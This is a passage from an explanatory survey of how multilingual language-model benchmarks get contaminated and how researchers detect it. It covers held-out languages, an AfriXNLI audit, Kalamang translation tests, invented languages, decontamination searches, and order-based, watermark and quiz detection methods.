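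Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024) found something similar with Google's PaLM 2 and 12 languages in *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*. They translated one set of 4,640 instructions and responses into all 12, so the content was the same whichever languages they tuned on. A score of 50 means that a model's responses in a language are as good as those of a model tuned on that language alone. When they divided the tuning examples among four languages, the average score in six languages left out of tuning was almost 50. The result may not hold for tests like XNLI, because the instructions were open-ended and another language model judged the responses.

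Unlike a comparison of Spanish with German, these two studies hold the test language fixed and change only whether the model was tuned on it, so the model's knowledge of the language from pretraining cancels out. Developers could use the same method to look for contamination, by tuning one version of a model with a benchmark's Spanish items and another without them. Outsiders usually can't, because they have only the finished model.

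Han and colleagues also ran two experiments that give reason not to read too much into a gap. In the first, they added the held-out tasks to the tuning data in the other language, and scores rose. Practice in one language evidently helped in the other, though this is task contamination and need not have involved any test items. In the second, they rewrote the instructions of the English tests in Korean and in the style of the Korean tuning data. The average score of the model tuned on Korean rose from 48.1 to 54.1 without further training.

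In *Aya Model*, Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024) were explicitly concerned about contamination but dealt with it differently. They tuned mT5 on 101 languages and held out tasks, as Sutawika and colleagues had done. They say they filtered their templated data "to avoid evaluation set contamination". They also left mT0 and BLOOMZ out of their comparisons on translation, summarisation and question answering, because xP3 contained the questions they used to score the models.

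When Üstün and colleagues compared Aya's open-ended responses with mT0's, they left out Russian, Serbian and Turkish because mT0 had not been tuned on them. This was fair to mT0, but those are the languages that someone checking mT0 for contamination would want. Aya has no held-out languages, since its tuning covers all 101 languages that mT5 learned in pretraining. Tuning models on more languages is good for the people who speak them, but it leaves evaluators with fewer languages for this check.

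Choosing the language is also a trade-off. If a model learned the language well in pretraining, the difference in ability may be small enough to estimate, but the pretraining text could include the test, and answers learned in another language are probably more likely to carry over. Using a language missing from pretraining reduces both risks. *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers deliberately leaked translation test items in Acehnese, Wolof and Yoruba to models not previously trained on these languages. Even 100 copies of each item produced no inflation. But the models scored below 2 BLEU with or without the leak, and scores that low give very little information about how inflated a model's other scores are.

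### A worked example: the AfriXNLI audit

Ogunade (2026), in *Structure, Association, and Decision Value*, chose languages specifically to avoid contamination. The study's main question was whether a small model's internal signals could show which questions to pass on to a larger model. Answering it required accuracy figures that reflected what the models could do, so Ogunade first audited the test, AfriXNLI. AfriXNLI keeps the English and French versions of part of XNLI and adds translations into 16 African languages, with 450 development items and 600 test items per language.

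The three models in the audit are fine-tuned classifiers, not instruction-tuned chat models. They are small, with 118 million to 560 million parameters, and they read two sentences and output one of three labels. Fine-tuning on a single task probably fixes that task's answers in a model more firmly than instruction tuning on a mixture of many tasks, so leaks may have larger effects here than in a model like BLOOMZ. But because the classifiers take no instructions, prompt wording can't distort the comparison.

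The audit had three steps, and none of them required access to the training data.

1. Ogunade looked for AfriXNLI's sentence pairs in XNLI's evaluation splits. Of the 1,050 English pairs, 1,047 were there word for word. This established where the questions came from, but not which models had trained on them.
2. Ogunade read each model's card, the page on which its developers describe it. The cards for MiniLM and mDeBERTa report training on XNLI's development data. The card for XLM-R-large mentions inference data in 15 languages but doesn't identify the splits.
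3. Ogunade scored every model separately on the development and test items. A model that had trained on only one of the splits should do better on that one, while a model that was simply good at inference should do about equally well on both.

Three of AfriXNLI's languages, English, French and Swahili, are also among the 15 in XNLI. Ogunade treated AfriXNLI's other 15 languages, all of them African, as the clean set. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the development score before the arrow and the test score after it.

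| Model | English | French | Swahili | 15 other African languages (test only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 88.7 → 76.0 | 92.7 → 72.0 | 89.1 → 62.2 | 41.0 |
| mDeBERTa | 100 → 89.0 | 99.8 → 86.7 | 99.3 → 74.2 | 54.5 |
| XLM-R-large | 99.8 → 100 | 98.7 → 99.5 | 97.3 → 97.8 | 52.3 |

MiniLM and mDeBERTa score 11 to 27 points lower on the test items than on the development items. This drop is much larger than chance would produce with 450 and 600 questions, and it matches what their model cards report. Comparing two splits in one language also controls for the model's ability, so if the splits are equally hard, the drop is the difference in score inflation.

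mDeBERTa's score drops from the development items to the test items by 11 points in English and 25 in Swahili, as the earlier formula predicts for a model that has memorised nearly the whole development split. Such a model scores almost 100% on that split in every language, so its score is inflated most in the languages where it would otherwise be lowest. mDeBERTa appears to be less than a point worse in Swahili than in English on the development items, but it is almost 15 points worse on the test items.

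Comparing the splits cannot show whether XLM-R-large trained on the test questions, because a model with no drop between splits may have trained on neither or on both. Scores in other languages help distinguish these cases. XLM-R-large answers all 600 English test questions correctly but averages 52.3% in the 15 African languages outside XNLI. Perfect accuracy on that many inference questions is suspicious in itself, and the model does not come close to it in any of the clean languages.

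Most of that 48-point gap could still be a difference in ability. As far as its card shows, mDeBERTa did not train on XNLI's test items, so it can serve as a control. Its English test score is 34.5 points above its average in the 15 languages. If XLM-R-large had the same difference in ability, about 13 of its 48 points would be inflation. The same calculation for Swahili gives about 26 points of inflation. Both estimates could easily be wrong by several points because the two models are not well matched. XLM-R-large scores 14.5 points higher than mDeBERTa in Amharic and 22 points lower in Igbo, and Ogunade could not identify what determines which model does better in a language.

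The audit establishes that the two tests overlap and that MiniLM and mDeBERTa were trained on the development items. Ogunade infers from XLM-R-large's behaviour that it was exposed to the test items, but calls this "not established" and bases none of the later results on it. The recommendation to leave out English, French and Swahili doesn't depend on it either, because the shared questions are reason enough when the models have trained on XNLI. Ogunade suggests running the same three steps before using any translated benchmark.

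Even the 15 remaining languages are not fully free of contamination. The models have not read these sentences in Yoruba or Zulu, but the sentences are translations of XNLI items, and the models trained on at least some of those items in other languages. Ogunade acknowledges that a model that transfers learning well between languages may keep some advantage, but could not find an uncontaminated inference test with similar coverage of African languages to measure that advantage. For XLM-R-large, the average advantage is unlikely to exceed about 19 points, since the model scores 52 and guessing alone would score 33.

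AfriXNLI could provide a more direct measurement. According to its model card, mDeBERTa was trained on the development items, and it shows no sign of having been trained on the test items. If answers carry over between languages, it should also do better on the development items than on the test items in Yoruba and Zulu, though it was not trained on either set in those languages. Ogunade reports only test accuracy for the 15 languages, so this comparison remains to be made.

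## The case for languages missing from all training data

A language left out of instruction tuning may still appear in the pretraining data, and so may tests published in that language. Some researchers therefore want a stricter test, using a language that is nearly absent from all training data or was invented for the test. NLP News' *True Zero-shot MT*, an essay on machine translation (MT), reserves the phrase "true zero-shot" for translating into a language with no pretraining data, using only material in the prompt. Few languages with existing benchmarks meet this standard.

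### Traces of other languages in pretraining text

Thai was not among the 46 natural languages that BigScience chose for BLOOM, but the training data contained some anyway. Sutawika and colleagues drew a random 1% of the documents in ROOTS, BLOOM's training corpus, and ran a language-identification program on each sentence in the sample of about 51 million documents. The program classified about 0.006% of the text as Thai. If that share holds for the whole corpus, BLOOM was trained on about 20 million tokens of Thai. Russian and Greek each made up 0.03%, German 0.21% and Japanese 0.54%. Burmese was the closest to absent, at 0.00003%. Over half of the Russian was in documents labelled as English, and another 19% was in computer code, perhaps because programmers write comments in their own languages.

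BLOOM read an estimated 20 million tokens of Thai, which is very little to learn the language from but more than enough to include a leaked test. XNLI has 7,500 items in each language. At 100 tokens an item, the whole Thai version would take up 750,000 tokens, under 4% of the Thai that BLOOM read. The same extrapolation gives about 700 million tokens of German, but the small BLOOM models that Dakle and colleagues tested on German XNLI barely beat guessing. Evidently, the text a corpus has in a language can be many times larger than a test and still be too little to make a small model competent in that language. Whether ROOTS contained any XNLI items remains unknown, because the probe only counted languages.

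Sutawika and colleagues also considered whether a model could beat guessing on Thai XNLI without understanding any Thai. They counted the character edits needed to turn the first sentence of each pair into the second. Pairs where the first sentence implies the second needed the fewest edits on average, and unrelated pairs needed the most. They judged these differences too small to explain the models' accuracy, so the traces of Thai remain one possible explanation.

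Models that their developers describe as English-only have the same problem. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, ran a language classifier over every line of five "English" corpora and part of a sixth. They estimated that each contained between 300,000 and 406 million tokens in other languages. C4 still contained non-English text after its makers had filtered it with a classifier. The estimates are rough because the classifier makes mistakes. When Blevins and Zettlemoyer read 200 lines that it had marked as non-English in a corpus of stories, they found that 55 were English, some of them in dialect.

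Blevins and Zettlemoyer then tested English models on labelling parts of speech in other languages. For RoBERTa, an English model from 2019, accuracy in a language rose with the amount of that language in its training text (rank correlations of about 0.5 to 0.7). Grammatical similarity to English predicted accuracy less well. The link with the amount of text was weaker for BERT and T5, which they attribute to how those models split unfamiliar scripts into tokens. The correlation doesn't prove that the stray text caused the ability, and they note that the obvious follow-up is to retrain the models on text verified to be English. But the result still undermines the assumption that a language missing from the developers' list is unseen.

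### How many languages are left

People speak around 7,000 languages, and NLP News reports that researchers have found web text in more than 1,500 of them. That leaves about 5,500 that might be missing from all training data. Far fewer of these have usable tests, and developers keep covering more languages. xP3 covered 46 languages, and a later extension covers 277. Google's MADLAD-400 translates 450. In 2024 Google Translate added Kanuri, which has about 9.7 million speakers. Companies rarely publish how much text in each language they train their models on, but according to NLP News, most large models have likely seen some text in most languages that are on the web.

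Models are also harder to test in languages missing from all training data. German was a convenient choice for testing BLOOMZ because a German version of PAWS-X already existed. Nobody has translated XNLI or XCOPA into a language with almost no web presence, and many such languages are mainly spoken and have no standard spelling. An evaluator has to find speakers, get their consent and write a test.

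Some researchers settle for languages that appear rarely in training data instead of ones that are missing from it. *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation* (2026) selected ten languages from recent additions to FLORES+, an expanded FLORES-200, partly because the test data was so new. This is a sensible compromise, but the ten languages will be a worse choice for any model whose developers collect web text after the additions went online.

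### Translating Kalamang from a grammar book

The best-known test of the stricter kind, Machine Translation from One Book (MTOB), uses Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The prompt contains a grammar of the language, a word list and about 375 sentences with English translations, and the model must translate new sentences in both directions. Kalamang uses the Latin alphabet, which makes it easy for a model to process, and has no widely spoken close relative that a model could draw on. The Kalamang-speaking community gave permission for the use of its data. Google argues in the Gemini 1.5 technical report, quoted in Slator's *Google AI Chief Touts Ultra Low Resource Machine Translation*, that a language with virtually no web presence forces the model to rely on the prompt.

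The usual score is chrF, which measures how many short strings of characters an output shares with a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. For comparison, Garrett Tanzer, the first author of the paper that introduced the test, learned Kalamang from the same materials. According to NLP News, he spent more than ten hours reading the grammar, then translated the test over several weeks. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) gives the early results for translating into Kalamang: 45.8 for the original model baseline, 57.0 for Tanzer and 59.1 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini's prompt could hold a million tokens, enough for the whole book.

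Later models did not all do better. Meta's *Llama 4* page reports that Maverick, the larger of two models, scored 54.0 translating into Kalamang with half the book and 50.8 with all of it. The smaller model, Scout, went from 42.2 to 39.7. For translation into English, the second half of the book made almost no difference to either model. The slightly lower scores with the full book raise doubts about how the models were using it.

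In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) investigated this by separating the book's example sentences and word pairs, which make up under a fifth of the text, from its explanations of the grammar. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash different combinations of these and scored it on 100 sentences. The scores below use chrF++, a variant that also counts matching words and two-word sequences, so they are not comparable with the chrF figures above.

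| Material in the prompt | Tokens | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Book, explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Book, examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Whole book, word list and 400 more sentence pairs | 113,400 | 43.7 | 46.1 |
| The same without the explanations | 29,400 | 40.7 | 46.6 |

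The explanations help less than a word list one-ninth as long. Adding them to the examples raises the score by 3.6 points for translation into Kalamang and not at all for translation into English. The 3.6-point gain may not come from grammar, because the explanations mention Kalamang words that the examples lack. Across all their prompts, Aycock and colleagues found that the share of the test's vocabulary that appeared in the prompt predicted the score well. When they laid out the examples more cleanly, with a word-by-word analysis under each sentence, the whole book's advantage shrank to 0.7 points. They also trained a small translation model on the book's sentence pairs for about an hour. It scored 34.2 into Kalamang, matching Gemini with the whole book in its prompt.

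The experiment used only a hundred test sentences, and the only prompted models were Gemini 1.5 Flash and an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Newer models that reason at length before answering may make better use of a grammar. But other work from the same period had similar results. Hus and Anastasopoulos, whom Shaw and colleagues cite, tried 16 languages and found that GPT-4 Turbo usually did better with only the dictionary and sentence pairs than with the full book. Shaw and colleagues found that sentence pairs were the most useful material for Kanuri, and that a grammar alone was better than an empty prompt but not enough to translate well.

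The first row of the table, where the model has no book, is the most relevant to contamination. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored about 11 there, well below the 18.9 its developers list for looking up each word in a dictionary. A model that had memorised the test's answers should do much better, even without the book. This control is easy to run and needs no access to training data. *MiniMax-01* (2025), a report on a long-context model, includes it alongside scores for half the book and the whole book. The control can still miss a leak, because a model that had read the grammar in training might recall little of it without the book but much more once the prompt included the first pages.

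Developers can also train a model to translate using reference material in the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) rewards a model for good translations made from grammatical notes and dictionary entries, with the aim of improving its performance on unseen languages. This training can raise a Kalamang score even if no Kalamang sentences have leaked. It is task contamination in the broad sense, and an evaluator comparing two models would want to know if only one had been trained this way.

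### When the study materials leak

The Kalamang grammar is a published book, and its source files are on the web. In *LINGGYM*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) built a test from 18 such grammars, including Kalamang's. They blanked out a word in each of 19,612 example sentences and offered four options. The best model reached 81% when the prompt included the grammar's explanation, an English translation and a word-by-word analysis. With only the sentence and the options, a model with no training data in the language should score 25% by guessing. All ten models did better than that, from 30% for a small Llama to 44% for a mid-sized Gemma. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that the models' pretraining data included some of the languages, since anyone could download the grammars from GitHub.

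They may well be right, but the scores have other possible explanations. One wrong option had an analysis that shared a long string of letters with the right answer's, and another was the closest to it in meaning. The right answer is therefore often the option that the others resemble, and a model can spot this pattern without knowing the language. Some of the languages are also close to better-known ones. Pichi is an English-based creole, in which "this girl child" is *di gɛ́l pikin*, and Papuan Malay is close to Indonesian. Together they supply a third of the examples. A better control would put the same questions to a model whose training ended before the grammars went online, or use new sentences from speakers.

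Shaw and colleagues came closer to this with Kanuri. They scanned a printed 1981 grammar that nobody had digitised, corrected the text by hand, and had native speakers translate 2,000 newly written English sentences. The test sentences could not have leaked beforehand, and the digital text of the grammar was also new. Google Translate already offered Kanuri, however, so the language was not unseen. The design therefore rules out earlier exposure to the test items but not to the language. Ruling out exposure to the items matters more for measuring inflation.

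Even a clean test of this kind becomes more likely to leak into training data once people use it. *SIEVE* (2026), which uses the Kalamang materials, prints no example questions, to keep them from leaking. But *LongBench v2* (2024) had already reused Kalamang data in a second public benchmark and printed a Kalamang sentence as a sample question. Kalamang's 200 speakers produce very little new text, so each copy of the test is a noticeable fraction of all the Kalamang on the web. Most of the Kalamang in a later model's training data could come from papers and datasets about testing models on the language.

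Scarcity also causes trouble because the same few texts have to supply both the training material and the test. *Data Contamination in Neural Hieroglyphic Translation* (Toutou, Harb and Basta, 2026) audited a test of translating Egyptian hieroglyphs into German. Earlier researchers had reported 61.5 BLEU, but their released model scored 37.0 when Toutou and colleagues ran it. The test had 50 usable sentences, and the German translations of 16 of them (32%) also occurred in the training data, ignoring minor differences such as punctuation. Most of the 16 were stock medical instructions, such as "Werde gekocht" ("be cooked"), which appeared 87 times in the training data.

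Toutou and colleagues scored five models on the 16 repeated test sentences and the 34 others. The models got 60 to 84 BLEU on the repeated sentences and 31 to 39 on the rest. Removing every document that had supplied a test sentence cut the training data by 28% but lowered one model's score on the repeated sentences only from 77.9 to 73.3. Eight of the 16 translations also occurred in other documents, so removing the source documents did not eliminate the overlap.

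I would not read the whole gap as inflation, though.

Stock phrases are short and easy to translate, and a model that has learned what a recurring formula means has learned some Egyptian. New sentences from similar papyri would contain many of the same formulas, so part of the advantage would remain on them. The audit also concerns models fine-tuned on the language, not models given material about it in a prompt. For a test like Kalamang, the equivalent precaution is to check whether the test sentences appear in the prompt's book or sentence pairs.

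### Invented and disguised languages

A language invented after a model was trained cannot have been in its training data. Older constructed languages, or conlangs, such as Esperanto and Klingon, may have been, because people have written about them online for decades. *ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 21 existing conlangs. To estimate exposure, Jeong and colleagues took up to 10,000 eight-token sequences from each language's texts and counted how often they occurred in the pretraining corpus of OLMo 2, an open model.

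For languages whose inventors adapted words from natural languages, more exposure correlated with better translation (0.73 and 0.56 for the two directions). Languages with made-up vocabularies showed no such pattern, although one would be hard to detect with only five languages. Open models were also much better at translating into English from languages with borrowed vocabulary, averaging 35.2 chrF++ compared with 14.5 for those with made-up words. For example, anyone who knows English can partly understand Interlingua's *libere e equal in dignitate*, while Kotava, whose vocabulary is made up, has *nuyaf is miltaf* at about the same point in the same sentence.

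When Jeong and colleagues added dictionary entries to the prompt, one model gained an average of 9.8 points for invented vocabularies and 5.1 for borrowed ones. A test meant to exclude prior knowledge therefore needs invented words, with their meanings in the prompt. The larger and proprietary models generally did better. Oddly, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored higher when writing Toki Pona, a language of about 130 words, than when translating it into English (an average of 52.1 versus 34.5), probably because its small vocabulary makes each sentence highly ambiguous.

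Researchers can also generate a new language for a test. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) does this with paired rules that build a sentence in two formal languages at once. One rule might put the verb between the subject and object in the first language and at the front in the second, while other rules match words in one language to words in the other. The model gets all the rules and a sentence in one language, and must translate it into the other. A program can generate as many new test items as needed and vary one property at a time. Accuracy fell markedly as the grammar grew and the sentences got longer. The typical errors were choosing the wrong word, inventing one, or leaving a word untranslated.

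Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, gave models descriptions of fictional languages without any example sentences. They chose rules that conflict with common patterns in ordinary text, so that a model relying on familiar word sequences would tend to get them wrong. They ran each model 50 times per rule, nearly always with three wordings of the prompt, and checked whether a model was following an instruction or just repeating words from it. For each rule, at least one model showed clear signs of following it, and some outputs matched the translation answer key exactly. The models were old by 2026 standards (GPT-4o and versions of Qwen, OLMo and Llama), and the study aimed to show that such rule-following happens at all. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how well current models would score.

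An invented language can have new words but familiar grammar. Taguchi and Sproat (2025), in *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs*, asked models to rearrange and mark up 45 English sentences according to nine sets of grammatical rules. Eight sets resembled real languages such as Turkish and Welsh, and the ninth combined features that rarely occur together. The models did better with common patterns than with rare ones, although putting the object first is in principle no harder than putting the verb last. A model's score in an invented language therefore depends partly on which real languages were in its training data, even when none of the answers could have leaked.

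The remaining option is to disguise a real language. A simple cipher swaps each letter for another, which hides the words but preserves the sentences' grammar and meaning. Researchers did this with Manchu to keep a model from using what it already knew of the language, and found that good dictionaries and parallel sentences in the prompt still helped a great deal. In principle, an evaluator can also measure prior knowledge directly by testing a model on the plain and enciphered versions with the same materials and subtracting the enciphered score from the plain one.

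The difference would reflect any leaked answers, but also legitimate knowledge of Manchu and the difficulty of reading unfamiliar strings of letters. The last effect can be large, since in the experiments with paired formal grammars, a mismatch between the two languages' writing systems alone could sharply reduce accuracy. Swapping the letters of a language the model doesn't know and comparing the scores would give a rough estimate of this effect.

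### Learning from the prompt is a different ability

A Kalamang score cannot replace the German score in the earlier subtraction. XNLI tests whether a model can draw inferences in a language it already knows, while the Kalamang test measures whether it can find and combine words from a long document. A model could be excellent at one and poor at the other, so a gap between the two scores would not estimate inflation in either.

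Removing the materials doesn't solve this, because the model can hardly do the task without them. Gemini's score of 11 points with an empty prompt is uninformative in the same way as the scores below 2 BLEU in the experiment that leaked Acehnese, Wolof and Yoruba items. Supplying the book raises the score only by changing what the test measures.

Tests in languages missing from all training data are most useful for finding out whether a model can learn an unfamiliar system of rules. For that question, a newly generated language is much better evidence than any public benchmark, provided the model is also tested without the language's dictionary and grammar as a control. To learn whether BLOOMZ's PAWS-X score is inflated, an evaluator would have to keep the paraphrase task and change only the language, for instance by translating the questions into an invented language and putting its dictionary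 and grammar in the prompt. Even then, a model that can work out what a question means in English might recognise it and remember the English answer.

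## The case for inspecting the data and the model instead

A left-out language gives only indirect evidence of a leak, because the evaluator has to estimate how much better the model knows one language than another. Many researchers prefer to look directly for the leaked questions, in the training data or in the model's behaviour, or to write a test too new to have leaked. These methods avoid that estimate, but they have other problems, several of which are worst in languages with little text.

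### Searching the training text

Decontamination means finding training items that match test items and removing them. Most developers look for long runs of shared words, as Wei and colleagues did for FLAN, although they only measured the overlap. *MultiSynt/MT* (Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues, 2026) ran a four-step search of this kind on about 155 million English web documents, which it translated into 36 languages to make a pretraining corpus.

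1. Put every test question into a standard form, for example by removing capitals and punctuation, and split it into words.
2. List every run of 8 to 13 words in the test and store the runs in an index.
3. Treat each training document the same way and look up its runs in the index.
4. Delete the whole document if a matching run occurs fewer than ten times in the corpus. Commoner runs are probably stock phrases.

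The PAWS-X sentence "in order to become Slovak, Derek must defeat a vampire assassin" has 11 words and therefore four runs of eight, the first being "in order to become slovak derek must defeat". The search finds a web page that quotes the sentence because the page contains the same four runs. It would miss a Spanish page with "Para convertirse en eslovaco, Derek debe derrotar a un asesino vampiro", which shares only the words "Derek" and "a" with the English.

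Developers can add the official Spanish version of PAWS-X to the index, but that only catches its exact wording. Another translator could just as well write "Para ser eslovaco, Derek tiene que vencer a un vampiro asesino", which shares no more than two consecutive words with the official version. Instruction data is especially likely to contain unofficial translations, because developers often translate it by machine, as Bactrian-X did. The last step may also leave in the most widely leaked questions, because a question copied onto ten or more pages looks like a stock phrase.

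Anyone who plans to translate a corpus should search it first, because translation can turn one leaked English question into 36 more copies that an English index won't find. Idahl and colleagues searched their English text for this reason, but used the filtered version only in a control experiment. They released translations of the unfiltered text because they judged the risk to be low. The search flagged 34,969 documents, about 0.02% of the total (the paper prints 0.0002%, apparently a proportion with a percent sign added). Two-thirds of them matched BoolQ, an English test of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, so many of the matches may be passages rather than questions. PAWS-X accounted for 136 documents, FLORES-200 for 51, XNLI for 31 and XStoryCloze for none.

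The control experiment compared two versions of a small model (0.6 billion parameters), one trained on the English text with the flagged documents and one without them. They scored about the same on five English tests throughout training. This isn't strong evidence that contamination was harmless, because only one of the tests, HellaSwag, had many matching documents (about 3,000). The other four had fewer than 300 between them, so removing those could hardly have changed the scores. The experiment also didn't include BoolQ or any test in another language. The match counts are more informative, and suggest that good English web text contains few questions from the multilingual tests, at least in their original wording.

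Test questions are more likely to appear in instruction-tuning data. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes the development of Apertus, a pair of Swiss models whose training data is public. The paper reports that models tuned on Tulu 3, an open collection of instruction data, had an average multilingual score of 0.510 before the data was decontaminated and 0.511 after.

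The scores on MGSM, a set of GSM-8K mathematics problems in 11 languages, did fall, from 0.187 to 0.176 when the models answered directly and from 0.332 to 0.320 when they first reasoned in the test language. One would expect a small drop if the removed items had inflated the scores. But when the developers then removed data with restrictive licences, the direct score rose to 0.212, so a change of 0.01 probably means little.

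The lack of an effect could mean that Tulu 3 contained few test questions, that training on them made little difference, or that the search missed some. Any translated or reworded question that the search missed was in both versions of the data and would have raised both scores equally, so an experiment like this can only measure inflation from the items that the search finds.

Removing test items from the training data doesn't remove other examples of the same task. The final tuning mixture for Apertus has about 50,000 examples based on GSM-8K, so its MGSM scores involve task contamination even if the data contains no test problems.

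### Testing whether a model recognises the questions

Outsiders can check the data behind Apertus, but most developers don't publish theirs. Three tests use only the model.

The first relies on the order of the questions. In many benchmarks the order is arbitrary, so a model that has never read the file should find the published order no more probable than any other. A model that has read it repeatedly tends to expect question 2 after question 1. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test. In its simplest form, an evaluator computes the probability that the model gives to the whole file in its published order, then shuffles the questions *m* times and recomputes it. If the model finds *k* of the shuffled versions more probable than the original,

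p = (k + 1) / (m + 1).

With 99 shuffles and none more probable, p is 0.01. Getting a much smaller p this way takes an impractical number of shuffles, so Oren and colleagues prefer to cut the file into blocks and shuffle within each one. For block *i* they calculate

sᵢ = log P(published order) − average log P(shuffled orders),

and use a t-test to see whether the average of these differences is above zero.

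Oren and colleagues tried their contamination test on a model with 1.4 billion parameters that they had trained on Wikipedia and ten test sets, each repeated between 1 and 100 times. The test detected all seven sets that appeared ten times or more and none of the three that appeared once. In further runs, detection became reliable at around four copies. They then checked four public models against eight English benchmarks and found little sign of contamination.

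*STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025) points out that the method works only if the model has read many of the questions in sequence, within one stretch of text. This is a basic limitation for instruction tuning, because developers usually turn each question into a separate tuning example and mix it with examples from other datasets. A model could train on every answer in PAWS-X this way without learning which question follows which.

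Rastogi and colleagues' own method, STAMP, uses wording to detect contamination instead. Before publishing a test, its creators have a language model rewrite each question several times. Each rewrite carries a different watermark, a slight statistical preference for certain words that depends on a secret key. The creators publish one version, chosen at random, and keep the others private. Later they check, question by question, whether a model assigns higher probability to the published wording than to the private ones. Because all the versions came from the same process, a model that hasn't been trained on the test should not systematically favor the published one.

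STAMP is sensitive. When Rastogi and colleagues added four benchmarks, once each, to 6.7 billion tokens of training text for a one-billion-parameter model, it detected all four with p-values below 0.001. It gave no false alarms on the same model trained without the benchmarks. But it has to be set up before a test is published. For existing tests, one can only compare the human original with a model's paraphrases, and Rastogi and colleagues warn against this because language models tend to prefer text written by language models. Even a simple word-count classifier could usually tell the originals from the paraphrases.

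The third method is to quiz the model. *Data Contamination Quiz* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2023) presents an original item from a dataset alongside three copies in which GPT-4 has replaced some words with synonyms. In one item from a news-summary test, a hotel chain is "investing £35m in opening three new hotels", while an altered copy has it "spending £35m to open" them. The prompt names the dataset, and the model must pick the version that appears in it or choose "none of these". The model answers with a single letter, so the quiz also works on closed models that don't provide the probabilities the other two methods need.

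Models often favour a particular letter whatever the options are. Golchin and Surdeanu therefore start with a quiz that contains only altered copies, to find the letters that the model picks less often than chance. They then put the originals in those positions and take the best result as the upper estimate. The lower estimate corrects for guessing:

(share correct − share that chose that letter before) / (1 − share that chose that letter before).

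If a model chose B 15% of the time without the original present and 40% of the time with it, the upper estimate is 40% and the lower estimate is (0.40 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.15), or about 29%.

All three methods depend on the model remembering exact wording or order, which is not the same as its score being inflated. Apertus's developers left some tokens out of the pretraining loss so that the model can't recite its training text. Such a model might pass all three tests and still have learned something from leaked questions.

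### Two audits of multilingual benchmarks

In *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks*, Ahuja, Gumma and Sitaram (2024) applied the order test to seven open models and seven benchmarks. (Sanchit Ahuja, the first author, is not the Ahuja who led the MEGA comparison.) They used 5,000 items per benchmark, spread across its languages, and shuffled each of 48 blocks 768 times. This took 15 days on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The test flagged 45 of the 49 model-benchmark combinations, including FLORES in all seven models. The exceptions were PAWS-X and XCOPA for Aya-23, and a summarisation benchmark for two versions of Llama 3.1.

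This high rate is surprising because the 2023 study found almost no positives, and the order of items in the benchmarks may explain some of it. XQuAD lists all its questions about a passage together, XNLI lists three second sentences for each first sentence, and FLORES takes several consecutive sentences from the same article. Shuffling separates these related items, so even an uncontaminated model may assign the published order a higher probability. If any block held items in two languages, shuffling would also have mixed the languages. Oren and colleagues guarded against this by running their test on a model trained only on biomedical papers, whose training data couldn't have included the benchmarks. Ahuja and colleagues report no such control. However, an earlier, smaller study using the same method found no contamination in three older models on XNLI and XStoryCloze, so the order of items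 in those files doesn't always produce a positive result.

Ahuja and colleagues also found identical results for the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma. They conclude that contamination happens in pretraining and persists afterwards. Their claim about when it happens goes too far, because the order test would probably miss questions added during tuning, where they appear one at a time and in random order.

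The October 2026 audit, *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, used STAMP and the quiz on seven open models, including versions of Aya, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. The benchmarks were already public, so the auditors had Qwen-3.5 write nine paraphrases of each item and compared these with the original. They flagged a model-language pair if p was below 0.05. For the quiz, GPT-4.1 wrote the altered copies of 100 items per language. Random guessing among the quiz's five options would score 20%.

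| Benchmark | Published | Model-language pairs flagged by STAMP | Originals picked in the quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X | 2019 | 67.9% | 32.6% |
| MGSM | 2022 | 45.5% | 30.9% |
| AfriMGSM (MGSM in African languages) | 2024 | 21.0% | 18.4% |
| Global MMLU (exam questions, mostly translated) | 2024 | 1.7% | 17.5% |
| FLORES | 2021 | 1.2% | not tested |
| INCLUDE (questions on regional knowledge) | 2024 | 1.0% | 18.8% |
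| MILU (exam questions in Indian languages) | 2024 | 0.0% | 21.7% |

Both methods rank PAWS-X and MGSM highest. This is the audit's most convincing result because the methods fail in different ways. PAWS-X still calls for some caution because the two sentences in each example share nearly all their words, which makes the second easy to predict from the first. If Qwen reworded the two differently, any model, contaminated or not, would assign the paraphrased pair a lower probability.

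The low rates are harder to interpret. At a threshold of 0.05, a sound test should flag about 5% of clean pairs by accident. Across FLORES, Global MMLU, INCLUDE and MILU, STAMP flagged 23 of 1,929 pairs when about 96 were expected by chance, so something evidently lowered the rate. Rastogi and colleagues warned about the most likely cause. If models assign higher probability to Qwen's paraphrases than to the human originals, that preference can cancel out the effect of having trained on the originals. The 0.0% rate for MILU is therefore weaker evidence of an uncontaminated benchmark than it looks.

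### Why the methods disagree

The disagreement is clearest on FLORES, where the 2024 report flagged all seven models and the 2026 audit flagged 1.2% of pairs. The audit attributes this to the difference between surface overlap and memorisation. But the 2024 report used the order test, which also depends on what the model has memorised, and didn't search for overlapping text.

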